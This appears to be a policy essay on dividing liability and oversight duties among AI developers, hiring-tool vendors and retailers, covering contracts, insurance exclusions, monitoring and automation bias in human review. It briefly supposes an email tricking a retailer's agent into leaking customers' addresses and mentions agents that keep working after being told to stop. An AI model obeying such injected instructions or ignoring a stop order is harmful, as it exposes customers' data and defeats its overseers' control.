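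The vendor is the best single party to hold responsible for the quality of the ratings, since it knows the task and can combine results from many employers. But it cannot make a recruiter read a résumé, and a large judgment could bankrupt a small vendor and leave most of the applicants without compensation.

Making the retailer solely responsible is simplest for the applicant. She knows who turned her down, just as Jake Moffatt knew which airline had refused him a refund, and she does not have to find out who supplied the software. But the retailer would then be responsible for faults it often cannot detect and can rarely correct.

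Dividing the duties by task fits what each company knows, but it can leave gaps. The vendor and the retailer may each assume that the other has told applicants about the tool. An applicant may also have to sue several companies and prove which was at fault. Lawmakers can ease that burden through joint and several liability, which lets her claim the full amount from any company that was partly to blame. That company can then recover the others' shares from them. This rule is hard on a rich company that made a small mistake, but without it the applicant loses part of her compensation if the company most at fault has no money.

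### Who would buy a $100,000 safeguard?

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who is responsible for oversight. Suppose a vendor sells its hiring tool to 50 retailers, and the tool has a fault with an expected cost of $400,000. Applicants bear $360,000 of this in lost pay. The retailers bear the other $40,000, or $800 each, because they miss some good workers.

The vendor can remove the fault for all 50 retailers by testing and correcting the tool once, at a cost of $100,000. If each retailer instead tests and corrects its own results for $20,000, the total cost is $1 million. Since the loss avoided is $400,000, only the vendor's fix is worth the money.

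With no liability, nobody buys the safeguard. A retailer would have to spend $20,000 to save $800. Even if the vendor could charge every retailer $800 more for a better tool, it would collect only $40,000 of the $100,000 cost.

Now suppose the retailers must compensate applicants in full and the vendor owes them nothing. Each retailer faces an expected cost of $8,000, which is still too little to justify spending $20,000. But it would pay the vendor $2,000, its share of the cheaper safeguard. Deployer-only liability can therefore work if the retailers know about the fault and can bargain with the vendor, though a family firm on standard terms probably can't. Some retailers may also hold back in the hope that others will pay. Even if each contributor pays the full $8,000, the vendor needs at least 13 of them to cover its costs.

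If the vendor owes half of the applicants' losses and the retailers together owe the other half, the vendor faces an expected cost of $180,000, so it buys the $100,000 safeguard without being asked.

| Rule | What the vendor saves by acting alone | What each retailer saves by acting alone | Who buys a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $800 | Nobody |
| Deployer-only liability | $0 | $8,000 | Nobody, unless enough retailers pay the vendor to do it |
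| Liability shared equally | $180,000 | $4,400 | The vendor |

These results assume that every injured applicant claims successfully, which is far too optimistic, since many will never know that the tool misjudged them. If only one in ten applicants succeeds, the vendor's expected cost under shared liability falls from $180,000 to $18,000, and the vendor has no financial reason to act. On these numbers, the vendor would act alone only if more than about 56% of the losses led to compensation.

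A legal duty to test the tool applies no matter how many applicants sue, so there is good reason to impose it alongside liability. But a regulator has to check compliance, and may demand tests that cost more than the harm they prevent.

### Why two informed companies can leave outsiders exposed

In the example without liability, even a careful vendor and careful retailers who know exactly what the fault costs could agree on a price that suits them all and leave applicants to lose $360,000.

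US lawmakers once relied on the expertise of the parties in a much larger market, the one for derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. In 1999 a group of senior financial officials advised Congress that sophisticated parties trading derivatives privately did not need the protections that ordinary investors did. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then exempted most of these trades from federal regulation.

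A unit of the insurer AIG sold derivatives called credit default swaps, in which it promised to pay large banks and other buyers if certain debts, many of them dependent on mortgages, went bad. AIG did not have to hold reserves against these promises as it would have for ordinary insurance. When the housing market fell, buyers demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion because officials feared the effects of its collapse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report treated the 2000 law as a turning point on the way to the crisis, though four of the ten commissioners dissented.

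AIG and the banks could decide whether a swap suited them, but neither had much reason to consider a shop worker who would lose her job in the recession that followed. The retailer and its vendor are in a similar position when they negotiate over a hiring tool.

The comparison fails, however, because AIG badly misjudged its own risk and nearly went bankrupt, so its case is partly about experts making mistakes. A hiring tool can harm outsiders even when both companies have judged correctly, because a retailer may get enough good workers from a tool that is unfair to older applicants.

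The harm also spreads differently. The swaps hurt the public mainly because big financial firms depended on one another and got into trouble together, whereas an unfair rating harms a particular applicant directly and does not make other companies fail. After the crisis, Congress required many derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. A rule like that protects companies against each other's failure but would not protect the applicant from an unfair rating.

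AI trade groups are asking for a narrower exemption than derivatives dealers got. The Business Software Alliance accepts duties for high-risk uses, and discrimination law would still apply. The derivatives case is a reason to avoid a broad exemption based on the buyer's expertise, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a narrower one would do.

### What the contracts say

Contracts determine which company bears the loss when something goes wrong. A vendor that builds its hiring tool on Claude under Anthropic's standard *Commercial Terms of Service* receives the model "as is", with no promise that its outputs are accurate. The vendor has to decide whether an output is suitable for its purpose and where a person should review it.

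Neither company can generally recover more from the other than the vendor paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months, and neither can recover lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses. If the vendor paid $60,000 in that period and a fault in the model costs it $400,000 in settlements with applicants, Anthropic would owe the vendor at most $60,000, even if Anthropic is liable. For trial versions of its services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

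The main exception to the limit is for indemnities, which are promises to defend the other company against an outsider's claim and pay any award. Anthropic indemnifies its business customers against claims that their authorised use of its services infringes someone's intellectual property. Anthropic could therefore have to defend a customer against a publisher's copyright suit and pay any award, but it would not have to do so for an applicant's discrimination suit.

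The customer's promise to Anthropic is broader, covering outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's policies. A résumé is an input, so on a literal reading the vendor might have to defend Anthropic against an applicant's claim even if the bias came from the model. The promise does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, and a state can void such clauses, as Colorado has for those that indemnify a party for its own discrimination. But an indemnity that still applied would weaken shared liability. If the retailers in the numerical example had promised to repay the vendor's half, the vendor would again save nothing by fixing the tool.

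The terms for agents also leave most of the responsibility with the customer. Anthropic's usage policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Its commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, with no stated exception for stolen credentials. OpenAI's (2026) terms for US government customers include a similar rule on account activity. A company that builds xAI's model into its own service remains responsible to xAI for each of its end users, who have no direct contract with xAI.

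Suppose a stranger's email tricks the retailer's agent into sending out customers' addresses. Under terms like these, the retailer or its vendor would probably bear the loss at first, although the developer is better able to train the model to resist such tricks.

These terms can reasonably be defended, because a developer may earn a few cents from rating a résumé and has no say in how the retailer uses the result. Under unlimited liability, it would have to charge much more or stop selling to small vendors. For the coat forecast, the parties can reasonably accept a low price and a low liability limit, and the retailer can keep some spare stock in case the forecast is wrong.

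The applicant did not sign the contract, so the contract's limit on liability does not bind her, but it still affects her. A vendor that cannot recover its losses from the developer may have less money to compensate her, and the developer has less financial reason to correct faults the vendor reports.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Many small companies rely on insurance to be able to pay. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it.

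The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The definition covers any trained model that can create content or responses, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would include a hiring tool built on a language model.

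The words "arising out of" could make the exclusion very broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

Rosanes also reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025. The records come from insurers' filings with state regulators, so they do not show how many customers have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them.

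These forms matter more for a warehouse robot than for the hiring tool, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damage and certain offences such as libel. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, a discrimination claim about a hiring tool would more probably fall under employment practices insurance, if the policy covers it at all. Fenwick reports that several insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to those policies too, and that a company can face such claims even if it only used a vendor's tool. The insurer Berkley has a similar exclusion for professional error policies, which a vendor might rely on. The retailer and the vendor could therefore both be uninsured against the same applicant's claim.

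Insurers have a good reason to be cautious. Lyons notes that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little history on which to base prices. Because the mistake is identical, the vendor can also fix it cheaply with a single correction. Lam argued that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

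Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, expects that some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium rather than exclude it. This would be better for applicants as well as businesses. An insurer that charged less for tested tools would give vendors a reason to test, whereas one that excludes AI has no reason to ask about testing. When insurers began excluding hacking from ordinary policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. In August 2026, Rosanes found no insurer offering a comparable AI product on state-approved terms, though Fenwick notes that a few specialised products exist.

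If insurance remains scarce, deployer-only liability will do little to protect people who apply to small firms, because the family firm could owe an applicant $50,000 and not have the money to pay.

### What a supplier cannot see

A supplier can supervise only what it can observe, and some business contracts prevent it from observing much. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the 30-day retention rule that took effect in June 2026 changed nothing for consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations for safety purposes. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. Anthropic had therefore monitored those business customers less closely than individuals, for confidentiality and not because anyone had found them safer.

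Developers now offer several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Who acts on a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the records | Prompts and outputs, subject to limits on staff access | The developer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of an alert | OpenAI can restrict the account, and the customer can investigate |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Its automated systems scan the records, but its staff need not read them | The customer |
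| Cohere's private deployment | Nothing | The customer |

Records can reveal coordinated misuse and also an agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's design still lets the company act against a customer that is misusing the model. Anthropic's design, which entered public beta in November, leaves that decision to the customer, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026).

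Confidentiality protects more than business secrets. Anthropic's customers mentioned privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read. Confidentiality also protects job applicants, because a thief can steal their résumés from any company that keeps a copy. McHire's weak password, for example, put millions of applicants' records at risk.

For the most serious misuse, a narrow alert seems a reasonable compromise, since it reveals little about honest customers and could help stop an attack. Developers can also withhold their strongest models from customers who refuse monitoring. Anthropic does not offer ordinary zero data retention wherever a customer can use the models it designates as needing extra safeguards, and OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for it.

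None of this helps the job applicant much. Anthropic's system looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. A thousand unfair "low match" ratings would look like ordinary office work. Someone has to compare results for different groups to find them. Instead of sharing résumés, the retailer could send the vendor only the number of applicants and the number of high ratings in each group, and the vendor could combine the counts from all its customers. The retailer would need to know applicants' age, sex or race, which many people would rather not give to an employer, so it should collect this information separately and keep it from recruiters.

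Private deployment is the hardest case. Cohere monitors for malicious requests and cuts off accounts that abuse its systems when it can see how people use a model. If the model runs on a customer's own servers or private cloud, Cohere works with the customer to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring.

This division makes sense for a hospital with a good security team. It fails if the customer has nobody to do the monitoring, or is the one misusing the model. Cohere also could not see whether a customer's hiring summaries omitted women's achievements. It can supply updated software when a customer reports a security flaw, but depends on the customer to notice and report an unfair summary.

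Private deployment is a reason to ask for more testing before delivery, because the supplier will have fewer chances to catch a fault later. The contract should also require the customer to keep records, check results and report serious problems. Those terms would barely reduce confidentiality, since the records could stay on the customer's servers.

### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

Developers' policies and several laws rely on a person at the deployer to check what the AI recommends. This is attractive because a recruiter, for example, can notice that a hiring tool has misread a job title, ask the applicant a question, and take responsibility for the decision.

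Decades of research on automation bias suggest that people are worse at overseeing automated systems than rules requiring human oversight assume. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of pilots and other people working with automated aids. It found this bias among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not reliably prevent it.

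*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by AI. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

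*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same weakness in hiring. The researchers asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They could be swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

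The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the result, so professional recruiters might do better. They might also do worse, because a recruiter who has to reject 570 low-rated applicants in four hours has about 25 seconds for each. Taking a short test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, which is a useful improvement but does not replace fixing the tool.

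Human review can still help when the reviewer has relevant knowledge the model lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. A shop manager who knows what the job involves may therefore be better able to improve on a rating than a clerk who has never worked in a shop.

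Ben Green objects to relying on human reviewers without evidence that they can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most require oversight that people cannot provide. He thinks a promise of human review can also make a bad algorithm seem acceptable and let the agency and its vendor avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show that its proposed oversight works, and then let the public review that case.

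Green was writing about governments, which owe citizens explanations that a private retailer may not owe, but his demand for evidence also applies to the retailer. It could occasionally give its recruiters résumés with ratings it knows to be wrong. If the recruiters correct only three out of 20, the human review is mostly a formality.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for a failure in an automated system they barely controlled. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. They had been relying on automation that left them with little practice for such an emergency.

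A recruiter could end up in the same position. The vendor can point to a contract that requires human review, and the retailer can point to the recruiter's approval of each rejection, even though she had 25 seconds for each decision. Blaming her would not compensate the applicant or improve the next rating.

Human review should therefore remain a duty, but the companies have to make it possible, and the vendor should test whether reviewers notice the tool's mistakes. Neither company should be able to blame the reviewer for a fault she had no realistic chance of finding.

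### Duties by task

For the hiring tool and similar products, dividing duties by task is better than choosing one responsible company, provided that someone checks for gaps. The division below applies whether or not current law requires it, and each part of it has a cost:

| Task | Who should do it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities and secure its weights | The developer | The developer is judging its own product |
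| Test the finished hiring tool for bias, and test again when the model changes | The vendor, with technical help from the developer | The cost falls hardest on small vendors |
| Report known faults and upcoming changes | The developer to the vendor, and the vendor to the retailer | Customers may ignore frequent notices |
| Set fair job criteria and decide whether the tool is suitable | The retailer | A family firm may not know how to judge a tool |
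| Tell applicants about the tool | The retailer, using a notice that the vendor builds into the application form | Knowing about the tool does not make a rating accurate |
| Review recommendations | The retailer provides time and authority, and the vendor provides reasons for each rating | Recruiters may still follow the tool |
| Limit what an agent can do | The retailer sets permissions, and the vendor supplies narrow defaults | Narrow permissions make the agent less useful |
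| Watch for serious misuse | The developer where it can run automated checks, and the customer on private servers | The customer may be the one misusing the model |
| Watch for unfair results | The retailer counts outcomes, and the vendor combines the counts | This requires sensitive information about applicants |
| Compensate people who are harmed | Any company partly at fault, which can then recover the others' shares | A rich company may pay for a poorer one's mistake |
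| Check that companies do all this | A regulator with access to their records | It may lack the staff or skill, as New York City did |
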